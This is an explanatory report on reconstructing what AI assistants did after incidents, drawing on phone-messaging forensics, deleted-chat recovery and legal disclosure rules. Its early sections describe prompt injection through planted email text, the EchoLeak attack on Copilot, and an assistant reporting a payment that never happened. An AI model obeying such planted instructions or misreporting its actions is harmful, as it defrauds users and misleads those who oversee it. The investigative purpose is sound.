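# Reconstructing what an AI assistant did after an incident: device records, developer logs and the lessons of messaging forensics

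## What has to be established after an incident, and where can the records be?

Digital forensics is the recovery and interpretation of evidence from computers, phones and networks, usually to establish what a person did with a device. AI assistants complicate this because those built around language models can now read a mailbox, run commands on a laptop or send a payment on someone's behalf, and some of those actions go wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an incident as an event involving the use of an AI agent that directly or indirectly causes harm. After an incident, an employer, insurer, regulator or court has to work out what happened from whatever records survive. Usually no single party holds all of them. Some are on the user's machine, some are with the company that runs the model, and some are with the bank or website where the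 assistant acted.

Investigators of phone messaging have long worked with records split in a similar way between a phone, a messaging company and another person's phone, so their experience is a natural guide. The term "AI forensics" can mean the investigation of AI systems, which is the subject here, but much of the literature uses it for AI tools that help with ordinary forensic work, such as classifying seized files. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) distinguishes the two meanings.

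### The investigator's questions

In an invented example, a bookkeeper asks an AI assistant on her laptop to pay the invoice that a supplier emailed that morning. The assistant finds the email, reads it and sends the money, but the account turns out to belong to a stranger. The bookkeeper may be right that she told the assistant to pay the supplier, but that establishes very little about what happened.

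*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines the traces left by OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and organises the work around questions that are easy to confuse. One is what the user asked. The exact wording matters because "pay the invoice" and "pay the invoice to our usual account" lead to different findings. The best source is normally the transcript, the ordered record of a session, which contains the user's messages, the model's output, the actions the model requested and their results. A transcript is one kind of log. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) counts any record generated by the use of an AI system as a log, including metadata such as timestamps and error codes. Examiners also use a broader term, artifact, for any trace left by software that they can interpret, such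 as a database row or a log line.

Investigators also have to establish what information the assistant had when it acted. Apart from what training has built into it, a model works only from its context window, which is all the text and data that the surrounding software gives it for a particular output. That can include standing instructions from the developer (the system prompt), the conversation so far, retrieved documents and notes from earlier sessions. The bookkeeper's employer needs to find out whether the supplier's real bank details were in the window, and whether the email contained a line that a fraudster had planted for the model to obey, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. OpenClaw does not keep a lasting copy of the context window it assembles, so Gruber and Hilgert had to approximate it from other files.

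Examiners also have to establish what the assistant did. An assistant can write "I have paid the invoice" when the bank has processed no payment, and a payment can go through without the assistant reporting it. Once examiners have a timeline of actions, they ask where each one came from. Gruber and Hilgert propose a scale for this: the user directly instructed the action, the agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction, the agent initiated it, or the evidence is insufficient to tell.

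The software may store much more than the user could see. With some model providers, OpenClaw forwards only the text marked as the final answer and leaves the intermediate reasoning and the details of each action on disk. A bookkeeper who saw only "Done" had no chance to catch the wrong account number. The employer's case would be different if the screen had shown her the number and she had approved it.

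The last question, why the assistant acted as it did, is the hardest. Many models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer or act, and a developer may release it in full or as a summary. The trace is weak evidence by itself because, as Ezell and colleagues point out, the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. They also list possible causes both inside and outside the session, including the training data, the system prompt, an unclear task, a faulty tool, and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that assembles the model's input and connects it to tools.

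They illustrate the difficulty with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data. From public information, they could tell that the attack worked, but not whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a trusted request or had identified them and complied anyway. To find out, they would need the logs, the reasoning traces and Microsoft's documentation of its defences.

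### From the laptop to the bank and back

The bookkeeper's request passes through several hands, and each can keep something.

When an employee types a message to an AI assistant in an app on her laptop, the app may save the message in its own files. A device-side record is data left on the phone, computer or server where someone used an app or an agent ran. The app then sends the message to the developer, the company that runs the model, whose servers can log the text, account, time and model version in a developer-held record. If her employer bought the assistant from a firm that builds on another company's model, that firm is the deployer, and its servers may keep another copy.

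Next, software assembles the context window and passes it to the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the context window usually disappears with the request unless someone has arranged to log it, which makes it some of the shortest-lived evidence. The model may then produce a reasoning trace and, where it needs to act, a tool call, which is a structured request naming a tool and the details to use with it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the customer's software or Anthropic's own servers, not the model, carry out the operation and return the result. A tool call therefore proves only that the model requested something, and an examiner needs the matching result to show that anything ran. Each call carries a unique identifier that links it to its result, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, so matching them is straightforward when the records survive.

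In the invoice case, the first tool call searches the mailbox. If the search runs on the laptop, the app then sends the developer a new request containing the earlier messages, the model's response and the text of the email. This cycle repeats until the model makes no more tool calls. The supplier's email has therefore passed through the developer's servers, and a copy may exist there, even though the bookkeeper never typed or attached it.

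A later tool call orders the payment. The bank receives the instruction, checks the credentials and records the amount, destination and time. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) notes that a deployer's log is better for understanding how a tool affected the agent's overall behaviour, while the tool provider's log can give more insight into the tool's own effects. The bank can show that the money moved but probably not what the bookkeeper asked for, and it may not even know that software placed the order.

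An outside service's records may show what an agent did without showing which model it used or who ran it. One example, from October 2026, appears in *Incident Investigations*, a series in which the nonprofit Transluce publishes instances of agent activity on the public internet. Agents used public web services to analyse a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner, apparently to answer a question from an AI benchmark, and one of them spread its code across 42 web addresses. Anyone could read about these actions, but the entry lists the model and operator as unknown.

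Finally the bank's confirmation travels back as a tool result, the model writes its answer, and the app displays it and perhaps saves it.

### One message between two phones

When someone sends a WhatsApp message, their phone encrypts it, WhatsApp's servers pass it on, and the recipient's phone decrypts it. Under end-to-end encryption, only the communicating devices hold the keys, so WhatsApp cannot read the content. A later version of WhatsApp's *Privacy Policy* explicitly lists the company among those who cannot read the messages.

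The company does not normally keep the message either. WhatsApp's *Privacy Policy* (2021) states that messages typically stay on users' devices, that the company's servers delete them on delivery, and that it holds an undelivered message in encrypted form for up to 30 days. The company still has a provider-held record, meaning the data that a messaging company keeps about an account and its use, such as the user's identifier and the time of sending. A user who turns on backup sends copies of messages to a service such as iCloud or Google Drive, and the recipient can keep, photograph or forward what arrives. Examiners can also sometimes recover deleted chats from a phone's database.

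Laid side by side, the two routes have the same three positions.

| Position | Message between phones | Request to an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User's device | Sender's phone: chats, media, app settings | Laptop or phone: app files, and a transcript if the agent ran there |
| Company in the middle | Messaging company: account data and metadata, with content held briefly in encrypted form | Developer and any deployer: potentially prompts, outputs, tool calls and results |
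| Other party | Recipient's phone: a copy of the message | Bank, website or other service: a log of what the agent did there |

The likeness is weakest in the middle row. A messaging company can relay text it can't read, but a model has to process text to answer it, so the developer may have the whole conversation for the length of its retention period (the time a company keeps a record before a rule deletes it). The bottom row also differs, though less obviously. In messaging, the recipient's phone holds the same words as the sender's, so an examiner can compare the two copies line by line. The bank received only an instruction that the model wrote after reading the bookkeeper's request and an email. Comparing the bank's log with the transcript therefore tests what was done, but not whether it was what she meant.

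### Three kinds of assistant

The location of the evidence depends heavily on where the assistant runs. Dubois and colleagues distinguish a chatbot, which holds a conversation and uses tools mainly to meet specific requests, from an agent, which works in a loop towards a goal and decides how to reach it. It also helps investigators to divide agents by whose computer runs the commands.

With a chat assistant, the model runs on the developer's side, and the device holds at most the app's copy of the conversation and some account data. Gruber and Hilgert sorted the published findings on the ChatGPT mobile app into their categories of evidence and found messages, uploaded files and account identifiers, but no reasoning traces and almost no records of actions.

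An agent that runs on the user's machine leaves far more records behind. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a typical example. The program and its commands run locally, while prompts and model outputs travel over the network to and from the model. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the program also stores session transcripts on the machine as unencrypted text. These transcripts are unusually full. Anthropic's guide to the agent's data folder warns that they include anything that passes through a tool, such as file contents, command output and pasted text. The user's machine may therefore hold the best record of the incident, with the developer's logs as a check on it.

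Claude Code on the web, by contrast, runs in a virtual machine that Anthropic manages, on a copy of the customer's code, and its outbound traffic goes through a proxy that supports audit logging. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's coding agent, Codex, can run either in containers that OpenAI manages or on the user's own computer. An examiner who seizes a laptop after a cloud session may find little beyond browser traces, because the commands did not run on the laptop.

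Real products don't fit neatly into these categories. OpenAI's *Architecture*, a guide for companies building on its agent service, describes a setup in which OpenAI hosts the program that runs the model-and-tool loop and maintains the session, but the commands can run in OpenAI's sandbox, on a customer's laptop or on a rented server. The hosted program can also call some outside tools directly, so an action may never involve the customer's machine. The customer may also have its own log, if it set one up. Codex, for example, can export a record of approvals and tool results to an organisation's monitoring system, but the export is off by default.

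Where a product's records are kept can also change while its name stays the same. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* explains that the university disabled Anthropic's desktop agent of that name because the conversation history existed only on each user's computer and the agent's activity did not appear in audit logs. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* says that organisations can now retrieve a server-hosted transcript of each Cowork session, with its prompts, responses and tool activity, although the beta leaves out Claude Code on the web. Investigators therefore need to know which version and which contract applied on the day of the incident.

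They should also remember that the developer may hold copies of data described as "stored locally". Anthropic states that Claude Science, another of its desktop apps, does not sync conversation history to the user's account. Prompts, responses and the file content that the model reads still go to Anthropic, which retains them.

### Reach, decay and custody

A record is of limited use to an investigator who cannot access it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical financial firm whose AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm can collect its own prompts, logs and tool-call records but cannot examine the model itself. The model's developer can examine the trained model and its training data. A regulator starts with the reported outputs and whatever the firm and the developer agree to hand over.

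Delay makes this harder because some evidence disappears quickly. The same paper ranks nine layers of evidence by how long they last, from the shortest-lived, the working memory of the chips that run the model, through the context window and data in transit, then logs and agent memory, to the training data. It recommends first collecting the shortest-lived evidence within reach, even if longer-lasting evidence would be more informative. But the shortest-lived layers often survive only where logging was already running, and the most durable ones usually belong to the developer. The people who first notice the harm often have the least access to the evidence that would explain it.

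Whatever they do collect needs a chain of custody, the documented history of who held a piece of evidence and how they kept it unaltered. For a disk or a file, the routine is well established: the examiner computes a hash (a short value that changes if the data changes), locks the copy against alteration and logs every transfer. An assistant's memory and document stores are harder to preserve because they keep changing with use, and a copy captures them at only one moment. If the bookkeeper goes on using the assistant while her employer decides whether to call anyone in, the notes it had on the morning of the payment may no longer exist.

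## How are deleted chats recovered from a phone?

A deleted chat disappears from the screen at once, but the phone may keep the text for hours or months. An examiner's chances of finding it depend partly on the app and partly on how much of the phone they can copy.

### Copying the phone

A seized phone can still receive messages, software updates and commands to erase its contents, so examiners first cut it off from every network, often by sealing it in a Faraday bag, which blocks radio signals. In *Forensic Traces of Messaging Applications on Android and iOS Mobile Phones*, Pärend (2021) describes how the examiner then copies the storage and, once the hashes of the original and the copy match, works only on the copy.

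The simplest kind of copy is a logical acquisition, in which forensic software collects the data that the operating system lets other programs export, much as a backup does. It can miss a lot of data, because some messaging apps keep their databases out of backups. A full file system extraction copies the files and folders themselves, including the apps' private databases, the temporary files beside them and system logs that never enter a backup. To do this, the software usually has to exploit a security flaw or obtain special privileges on the phone. A physical extraction copies the storage bit by bit, including space that no longer belongs to any file, but encryption makes most of that space unreadable on recent phones.

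SWGDE's *Best Practices for Mobile Device Forensic Analysis*, guidance from a working group of forensic practitioners, warns that a logical copy may hold only part of an app's data. If the forensic software does not support an app, the guide suggests opening the chats on the phone and photographing them.

Recovery depends as much on whether anyone has unlocked the phone since it last started as on the method used. Modern phones encrypt files with keys that depend on the user's passcode. Until someone enters the passcode after a restart, most of those keys are unavailable and forensic software can read little of the user's data. Examiners call this state "before first unlock". Once the user has entered the passcode, the phone keeps many of the keys in memory until it shuts down or restarts, even while the screen is locked. An extraction tool may therefore be able to read the chats on a locked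 phone, but not after its battery has run flat, so examiners try to keep a seized phone powered.

### One message in the database

Many messaging apps, and some AI chat apps, store chats in SQLite, a small database program that keeps its tables in an ordinary file. WhatsApp's file is ChatStorage.sqlite on an iPhone and msgstore.db on Android. Each message is a row, with columns for details such as the text, sender and time. SQLite packs the rows into fixed-size blocks called pages, often 4,096 bytes long. The file can be hard to find. Pärend put ten messaging apps on an Android phone and an iPhone and copied both phones with four forensic tools, but the tools' reports did not contain a database for every app.

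Suppose someone sends the message "Meet at the depot at nine", and the app stores it as row 42. In a mode that many apps use, SQLite first writes a new version of the whole page that contains the row to a second file, the write-ahead log, whose name ends in "-wal". Every so often, it copies the latest pages from the log into the main file, an operation called a checkpoint. It then starts writing from the beginning of the log again without necessarily erasing what was there, so the message may exist in both files. If the app has a search function, a full-text index may hold a third trace, because it lists each word ("depot", "nine") with the rows that contain it.

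The sender now deletes the message. SQLite removes row 42 from the page's list of live rows and marks its space as free, but usually leaves the text where it was. SQLite's documentation warns that forensic analysis can recover such content. *Secure delete in SQLite* shows that the string "helloworld" is still in the file after the row containing it is deleted. SQLite typically overwrites only the first four bytes of the freed space, to record its size and where the next free space starts. This damages the row's stored length and number but rarely its text.

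The deletion also goes through the write-ahead log, so until the next checkpoint the main file still contains the old page, where row 42 appears live. An examiner who copied the main file without the log would conclude that nobody had deleted the message. Working on a copy is safer, because opening the original database in ordinary software and then closing it can trigger a checkpoint and remove the log, along with any older versions of the page.

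How long the text lasts depends on what else is on the page. If the page still holds messages that haven't been deleted, SQLite may put a new message in the gap or push the remaining rows together. The app's developer cannot control which happens, according to a reply in *Deleted rows not in FreeList*, a thread on SQLite's user forum. A short new message such as "OK" might overwrite only the end of the old row and leave "Meet at the depot". If the user deletes a whole conversation and the page has nothing else on it, SQLite adds the page to its freelist, a list of pages that new data can use. The file does not shrink by default, according to SQLite's documentation, so the page can remain intact until the app needs the space.

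A fragment from a gap or a free page is weaker evidence than a live row. It shows that the words were once in the database, but the bytes that recorded the sender, the time or the chat may be gone.

The search index can preserve words from a message after its row has disappeared. When an app deletes an entry from SQLite's current full-text index, SQLite normally adds a marker that cancels the entry and leaves the original in place until a later clean-up. Phoronix's *SQLite 3.42 Released With "Secure Delete" Command* reports that version 3.42 added an option to remove these traces too.

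### What ends recovery

An app can clean its database with the VACUUM command, which rebuilds the file from live content, without the gaps and free pages. It can also turn on SQLite's secure-delete setting, which is normally off and, according to SQLite's documentation, overwrites deleted content with zeros. SQLite (2017) added a faster variant that zeroes most deleted content but can leave some on free pages, so an examiner who knows that an app uses "secure delete" still has to find out which variant.

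Neither measure controls where the phone physically stores the file's data. O'Reilly's *SQLITE_SECURE_DELETE* points out that the phone's file system may write the zeros to a new block of storage and leave the old data in the previous one. This matters less on an encrypted phone, where the old block is unreadable without its key.

Some apps encrypt the database itself. Signal, Wickr and Threema use SQLCipher, a version of SQLite that encrypts every page, including the free ones. According to a reply in *Forensic Recovery of Deleted Data*, a discussion on the SQLCipher makers' forum, nobody can read deleted messages without the key. Someone with the key could in theory decrypt the database and search its free pages like those of any other database, so SQLCipher has also zeroed freed pages since version 2.0.5. Once every copy of the key is gone, as after a factory reset that destroys the phone's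 keys, having the file no longer helps.

Examiners often have to recover deleted chats before the app overwrites them with new data. McGee (2022), a forensic examiner, notes that this can happen quickly in sms.db, the database behind Apple's Messages app. He found that on iOS 14 and later, a system folder called Biome can also hold recent messages, but an examiner needs a full file system extraction to reach it.

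### Testing disappearing messages

Many apps now delete messages on a timer. Heath, MacDermott and Akinbi (2023), in *Forensic analysis of ephemeral messaging applications*, tested how well this deletion works. They exchanged texts, photos and videos between an iPhone 6s and a Samsung S6, logged every item, disconnected the phones from the network and then tried to recover the items with commercial forensic tools. Seven groups of tests covered Snapchat, Telegram's secret chats, and WhatsApp on phones, in the cloud and on a desktop computer. The iPhone allowed only logical extractions, while the Samsung also allowed a physical one.

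WhatsApp's timer turned out to be a column in the database. A message of 17 November carried an expiry time of 24 November, and the app compared this with the phone's own clock, without asking a server. The results on the phones were very uneven:

| Test | iPhone 6s | Samsung S6 |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp after the timer expired | 10 of 12 items in full, blurred thumbnails of the other two | No texts or photos, four empty video entries |
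| WhatsApp with the clock set two days ahead | Two ordinary messages and one blank entry | Texts, but no full photos or videos |
| WhatsApp with the clock set two days back | All eight items | All eight items |
| Snapchat | Nothing | 11 of 14 items |
| Telegram secret chat | Nothing | Texts and photos after manual decoding, no videos |

The figures for WhatsApp after expiry come from Cellebrite's tool. Across both phones, it recovered 75% of the items in full before the timer ran out and 42% afterwards. XRY, a competing tool, recovered 50% before and none afterwards. A finding of "no messages recovered" may therefore reflect the tool's limits more than the phone's contents.

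The iPhone's near-complete result probably came about because the testers had switched the phone off soon after sending the messages, and WhatsApp can't delete anything while it isn't running. When they set the clock ahead in the next test and restarted the app, the disappearing messages were gone. The Samsung doesn't fit this explanation, because it lost its messages in the first test and kept the texts in the second. Heath and colleagues say they do not know why the two systems differed. They traced some of the Samsung's deleted data to the write-ahead log, and suggest that the iPhone's logical extraction may not have included the equivalent file.

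The paper's test appears to show that setting a phone's clock back can delay the deletion of messages, not that it can reverse it. The paper reports that the method worked even after the messages had expired, but the testers' log records a 24-hour timer and a clock change about two hours after the last message. The method also changes the evidence, and British police guidelines tell investigators not to alter data that a court may rely on. Heath and colleagues treat the clock change as a last resort that needs full documentation.

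The paper's conclusions about Snapchat and Telegram on the iPhone are stronger than its data support. It credits Telegram with a "commendable sanitisation procedure" because the examination recovered nothing. But the examination also failed to recover two ordinary Telegram messages that had no timer, and the paper's summary concedes that the extraction did not collect the databases. The result therefore doesn't show what Telegram had deleted. The Snapchat result on the Samsung also needs some care, because the log shows that the phone was switched off soon after the last message, and the paper reports no later extraction for comparison.

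The Telegram test on the Samsung better shows what an examiner can add. Cellebrite's tool wrongly dated the secret chat to 2015. The testers opened the database by hand, decoded the raw bytes and found the correct times, some of the text and the file name of a photo. The file name led them to the original image, even after the timer had expired. SWGDE recommends this kind of manual check, along with comparing the results of several tools and looking at what the phone itself displays.

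The other locations produced less. The iCloud copy of WhatsApp gave message times without readable content before the messages expired, and almost nothing afterwards. For the Samsung, authentication failed for the Google Drive backup, and a connection through WhatsApp Web recovered part of the chat before expiry and none of it later. Both routes need the user's credentials and break the phone's isolation from the network. On a Windows machine linked to WhatsApp, the testers found no message text on the disk. They found three photos in working memory, but only while the app was open and the timer had not run out.

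The phones were already old in 2023, running iOS 12.1 and Android 7, and toolmakers have since added support for disappearing messages, so the percentages are a poor guide to what can be recovered from a phone seized today. Recovery will probably still depend on the extraction method and on whether the app has run since the messages expired.

### Deleting for one person or for everyone

WhatsApp and Telegram let a user delete a message from their own view only or from everyone's. "Delete for me" leaves the recipient's copy in place, so the easiest way to recover the message is often to examine the recipient's phone. "Delete for everyone" also sends an instruction to the other devices, and the app on each one has to delete its copy. A phone that is switched off or in a Faraday bag cannot receive that instruction and may still hold the message.

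Heath and colleagues deleted two WhatsApp messages during the test with the clock set ahead. Both left entries on the Samsung, one reading "You deleted this message" and the other "Deleted by the sender". These entries would tell an examiner that each side had sent and then deleted a message, but not what the messages contained. The iPhone yielded neither entry, but it had lost nearly everything else in that test too, so their absence doesn't show that WhatsApp handles such deletions differently on iOS.

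Heath and colleagues' cloud test may contain another trace of the same kind. The WhatsApp Web copy lacked two texts for which the testers' log gives a deletion time. The iCloud copy contained system entries beginning with "Revoke". Heath and colleagues took these to mean that someone had turned on the timer, but the entries could equally be records of the two deletions.

When a user deletes a message in Apple's Messages app on iOS 16 or later, it first moves to a "Recently Deleted" folder while its content stays in sms.db, as McGee explains in an article for the forensic software company Belkasoft. After this soft deletion, the user can still restore the message or delete it permanently. Messages keeps chats forever by default, so McGee infers that if a conversation took place and is now missing, somebody probably deleted it. This inference depends on evidence that the conversation took place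 in that app. It also doesn't show who deleted the conversation or on which device, because Apple devices that share an account can synchronise their messages.

Lawyers use differences between the messages found on different devices as evidence. During the seditious conspiracy trial of members of the Proud Boys, a US far-right group, prosecutors showed jurors a Telegram chat about the storming of the Capitol. Daily Kos' *Follow along for Day 16 of the Proud Boys seditious conspiracy trial* reports that one comment was found only on two defendants' devices, and that other messages in the exchange were missing. A forensic examiner testified that someone had deleted the missing messages, and that only the people who posted them could have done so. That conclusion depends on who the app allowed to delete messages at the time. Telegram can let a group's administrators remove other members' messages,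 so an examiner would have to rule that out.

### The Signal messages in the notification store

In one case, the FBI recovered messages without relying on the messaging app's database. On 4 July 2025, a group set off fireworks and vandalised property outside the Prairieland Detention Center, an immigration facility in Alvarado, Texas, and one of them shot a police officer, who survived. Nine defendants went on trial in federal court in 2026. Prosecutors presented group chats from Signal, an end-to-end encrypted messaging app, that allegedly detailed planning before and after the event, KERA News (2026) reported. The defendants said they had planned a noisy demonstration and never intended violence. Witnesses testified that many in their circle used Signal and that chat members often knew each other only by the names they had chosen there, KERA News (2026) had reported a day earlier.

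One of those witnesses, Lynette Sharp, had pleaded guilty to providing material support to terrorists. The FBI recovered Signal messages from her iPhone even though the app was no longer on it. 404 Media's *FBI Extracts Suspect’s Deleted Signal Messages Saved in iPhone Notification Database* first reported this, based on accounts from several people who had heard the FBI's testimony. 9to5Mac's *FBI used iPhone notification data to retrieve deleted Signal messages* quotes a summary of Exhibit 158 from a website run by the defendants' supporters. The summary attributes the messages to "Apple's internal notification storage" and says that all of them were incoming. A forum user called frocalannifo quoted the supporters' notes, which date the exhibit to 10 March 2026, the twelfth day of the trial.

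When a message arrives, Signal decrypts it on the recipient's phone. If the user allows previews, the app then passes the text to iOS, which displays it on the lock screen. The phone can then hold two copies, one in Signal's encrypted database and another in a store that belongs to iOS. Removing Signal deletes its database, but in this case it did not clear the iOS store, so the text could be recovered without breaking Signal's encryption. *When deleting Signal is not enough* (2026) therefore treats the case as one of data persistence in iOS, not a failure of Signal's cryptography.

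The recovered messages did not include Sharp's own, because a phone does not notify its owner of messages she sends. Messages that arrived without a preview would also be missing. *FBI Extracts Deleted Signal Messages from iPhone Notification Database* (2026) quotes a courtroom observer who said that iOS stored the text only if the user's settings allowed previews on the lock screen. The notification store could therefore show what other people had written to Sharp, but not whether she had read it, agreed with it or replied. An examiner would need another participant's phone to fill in her side of the conversation.

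The method is also unclear from the public account, which comes from courtroom notes and the recollections of people who were there. It does not establish whether the phone was locked, whether anyone had unlocked it since it last started up, or which tool the FBI used. 9to5Mac speculates that agents may have worked from a backup of the phone.

Forensic examiners had known about this kind of source for years. Blay and Brignoni (2022), one from a Florida sheriff's office and the other from the FBI, described notification logs in an iOS system folder as a potential "goldmine" that could show content no longer on the phone. Brignoni's free software can turn these logs into a report. Android's optional notification history can similarly preserve message previews.

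The court sentenced the demonstrator who shot the officer to 100 years in prison and other defendants to decades, according to *8 convicted in Texas immigration center shooting and protest are sentenced* (Stengle and Marcelo). *Ninth Prairieland defendant sentenced to 50 years in prison* (Osibamowo, 2026) reports that a ninth defendant received 50 years and that six people who had pleaded guilty received between two and 15 years. It is hard to tell how much the recovered notifications contributed, because the prosecution also had other Signal chats, political literature and testimony from defendants who had made plea deals.

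### Apple closes the source

Apple changed iOS six weeks after the testimony. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.4.2 and iPadOS 26.4.2* (2026), dated 22 April, says that because of a logging issue, notifications marked for deletion "could be unexpectedly retained on the device". *About the security content of iOS 18.7.8 and iPadOS 18.7.8* (2026) lists an update to the same notification service for older iPhones on the same day. Neither notice mentions the trial, but Information Age's *Apple patches bug used to read deleted messages* (2026) reports that Signal publicly linked the fix to 404 Media's reporting and thanked Apple.

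Apple told 404 Media that the update also deletes notifications the phone had already saved (*Apple Fixes Bug That Let FBI Extract Deleted Signal Messages*). Apple did not say how long the saved notifications had remained accessible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Apple Fixes iOS Notification Bug Exposing Deleted Messages*, so even on an iPhone without the update, an examiner can't assume that the store goes back to any particular date.

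Apple's fix covers only notifications that the phone should have deleted, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *After news report reveals security flaw, Apple issues update*. Notifications that remain on the phone are still available to anyone who can extract them, and the update does not affect the push-notification data that companies hold. The article advises Signal users to choose the setting that displays neither name nor message, which keeps the text out of notifications.

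An empty notification store on an iPhone that has installed the update is not evidence that no messages arrived, so an examiner now needs to know the iOS version to interpret one. If a seized iPhone with an older version goes back online and updates before anyone copies its data, the update may destroy the only remaining copy of a chat.

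## What can a messaging company hand over?

If a phone is missing, locked or wiped, investigators can still ask the company that carried the messages for its records. Signal, WhatsApp, Apple and Telegram store different data, and only some of them hold the keys to decrypt it. Which stored records investigators can legally obtain also depends on the type of legal demand they use.

### Subpoenas, orders and warrants

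In the United States, the legal demand investigators need under the Stored Communications Act depends on the kind of record. With a subpoena, which usually needs no judge's approval, they can get basic subscriber records, including a customer's name, address, session times and length of service. For most other metadata, they need a court order under section 2703(d), which requires giving a judge specific facts showing that the records matter to a criminal investigation. For message content, they generally need a search warrant, which requires probable cause.

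All of these demands cover data that the company already has. A pen register order instead requires the company to record whom a person communicates with and when, from the date of the order onwards. A wiretap order covers the content of new messages, but it helps only if the company can read them. According to its *Legal Process Guidelines* (2025), Apple can intercept a customer's email under a wiretap order but cannot intercept iMessages.

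Investigators can ask a company to preserve an account while they prepare their application, since records can expire in the meantime. Apple makes a single copy of the account's existing data and keeps it for 90 days, which can be extended once by another 90. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, takes a similar snapshot and discloses nothing from it until it receives formal legal process, according to its *Government Requests for User Data*. These snapshots don't include messages sent later or messages the company had already erased.

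Employers and private litigants mostly cannot use these routes. According to a January 2025 version of WhatsApp's *Guide for Law Enforcement*, the company will not respond to anyone outside law enforcement who uses its request channels. Even when a user consents to disclosure, WhatsApp tells the police to have the user download the account information personally. A company investigating its own staff will therefore depend almost entirely on the employees' phones.

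### Metadata without content

A messaging company that can't read end-to-end encrypted messages still has to know where to deliver them. When a phone connects, the company's server also gets the phone's internet (IP) address and the time of the connection. The company therefore has to handle some metadata, but it can choose how much to store. Signal and WhatsApp use the same underlying encryption protocol but keep very different records.

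Signal keeps the least data. Its *Response to Order Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2703(d) & 3512* (2021) answered a court order, made at Luxembourg's request, for many categories of data. For any given phone number, Signal could supply only the time the user created the account and the date it last connected to Signal's servers. Santa Clara County, California, used a stronger legal demand, a search warrant, to seek names, correspondence, contacts, groups and call records. Signal supplied only the same two items because it had no other data to give.

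Prosecutors seem to have learned how little Signal can hand over. In March 2026, Signal (2026) published a grand jury subpoena from Washington, DC, that covered 37 phone numbers and asked only for the dates each account was created and last connected. Seven of the numbers had no account. For 24 others, Signal had no information from the period the subpoena covered, and it supplied data for the remaining six. There were probably so many blanks because Signal keeps only the latest connection date. If someone joined before the period and was still using Signal after it, neither date falls inside the period, so an active account can yield less about a past event than an abandoned one. In November 2026, Signal announced another subpoena from the same court on its *Government Requests* page.

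WhatsApp can disclose more. According to WhatsApp, investigators can use a subpoena to get a user's name, email address, IP address, the date they joined and the date they were last seen. With a 2703(d) order, they can also get the numbers the user has blocked or that have blocked the user. With a warrant, they can get the user's address book, group information, profile photos and "about" text, which the company treats as stored content. They can't get delivered chats, because WhatsApp no longer has them. It doesn't normally keep a log of them either, so its records may not even show that two people exchanged messages last month.

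A messaging company can start logging a user's metadata when ordered to. *Lawful Interception of Communication by Security and Intelligence Organizations* (Geist, 2024) explains that once WhatsApp approves a legal request, it records whom the user communicates with, the time, the IP address and whether it was a text or a call. US investigators can obtain a pen register, an order for this kind of logging, without showing probable cause. IAPP's *DEA targets unknown Chinese WhatsApp users with pen registers* (2022) describes how the US Drug Enforcement Administration had WhatsApp monitor seven users in China and Macau whose identities the agency did not know.

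Some WhatsApp text does reach the company in readable form. ProPublica's *How Facebook Undermines Privacy Protections for Its 2 Billion WhatsApp Users* described the work of WhatsApp's reviewers, who receive recent messages from a chat when a user reports it. Businesses can also have Meta run their end of customer conversations, and Meta's *Data Privacy & Security* gives a maximum retention period of 30 days for those messages. Bloomberg's *US Has Investigated Claims WhatsApp Chats Aren’t Private* (2026) reported that US Commerce Department agents had examined claims by former Meta contractors that they and some Meta staff had "unfettered" access to WhatsApp messages. Those claims contradict what WhatsApp tells users and the police, but they are allegations, and investigators can't plan on getting chats that way.

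Before a phone sends an iMessage, it asks Apple's servers whether the recipient's number or email address can receive one. Apple keeps logs of these queries for up to 25 days and discloses them under a 2703(d) order or a warrant. Apps such as Contacts and Phone can also trigger a query, and Apple cannot tell which app did, so a query does not show that anyone sent or tried to send a message. Apple had already told police that the logs don't prove communication when The Intercept's *Apple Logs Your iMessage Contacts and May Share Them With Police* (2016) reported on them. An investigator who treats the log as a list of the people someone was messaging could easily accuse the wrong person.

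### Telegram's two kinds of chat

Telegram's ordinary chats, which the company calls cloud chats, are not end-to-end encrypted. Users have to turn on a separate feature, Secret Chats, for each private conversation. In *Telegram is not really an encrypted messaging app* (2024), the cryptographer Matthew Green argues that Telegram should not be called an encrypted messenger because end-to-end encryption is off by default. Telegram does encrypt cloud chats, but it holds the keys, so someone can log in on a new phone and see years of old messages. Of the chats these services carry, cloud chats are therefore the most like conversations with an AI assistant, whose developer normally has access to the text.

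In a secret chat, the two phones generate a key between them, and Telegram's *FAQ for the Technically Inclined* states that the server never has it. Telegram does not store these chats. According to a privacy policy clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, Telegram also keeps no message logs for them, so "after a short period of time" it no longer knows who wrote to whom.

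Telegram argues that cloud chats are also well protected from governments. Its *End-to-End Encryption FAQ* says that the company splits the decryption keys into parts and stores them away from the data, under legal entities in different countries, so a government would need several court orders from different jurisdictions to force it to hand over a chat. This could be a serious obstacle for a prosecutor, but it is a legal and organisational one, and a single company controls all the parts. If a chat is end-to-end encrypted, the company cannot hand over its contents even if every court orders it to.

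Telegram undertakes to disclose much less than it holds. The policy clause quoted by ConductAtlas covers a suspect's IP address and phone number, after a valid judicial order, and does not mention messages. Until September 2024 the clause applied only to terrorism suspects. *Telegram expands cooperation with authorities beyond the scope of terrorism* (Schneider, 2024) documents that the company then extended it to suspects in any criminal case that involves a breach of its terms of service. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, whom French authorities had arrested a month earlier, wrote on Telegram that little had changed and that the company had been able to disclose such data in most countries since 2018.

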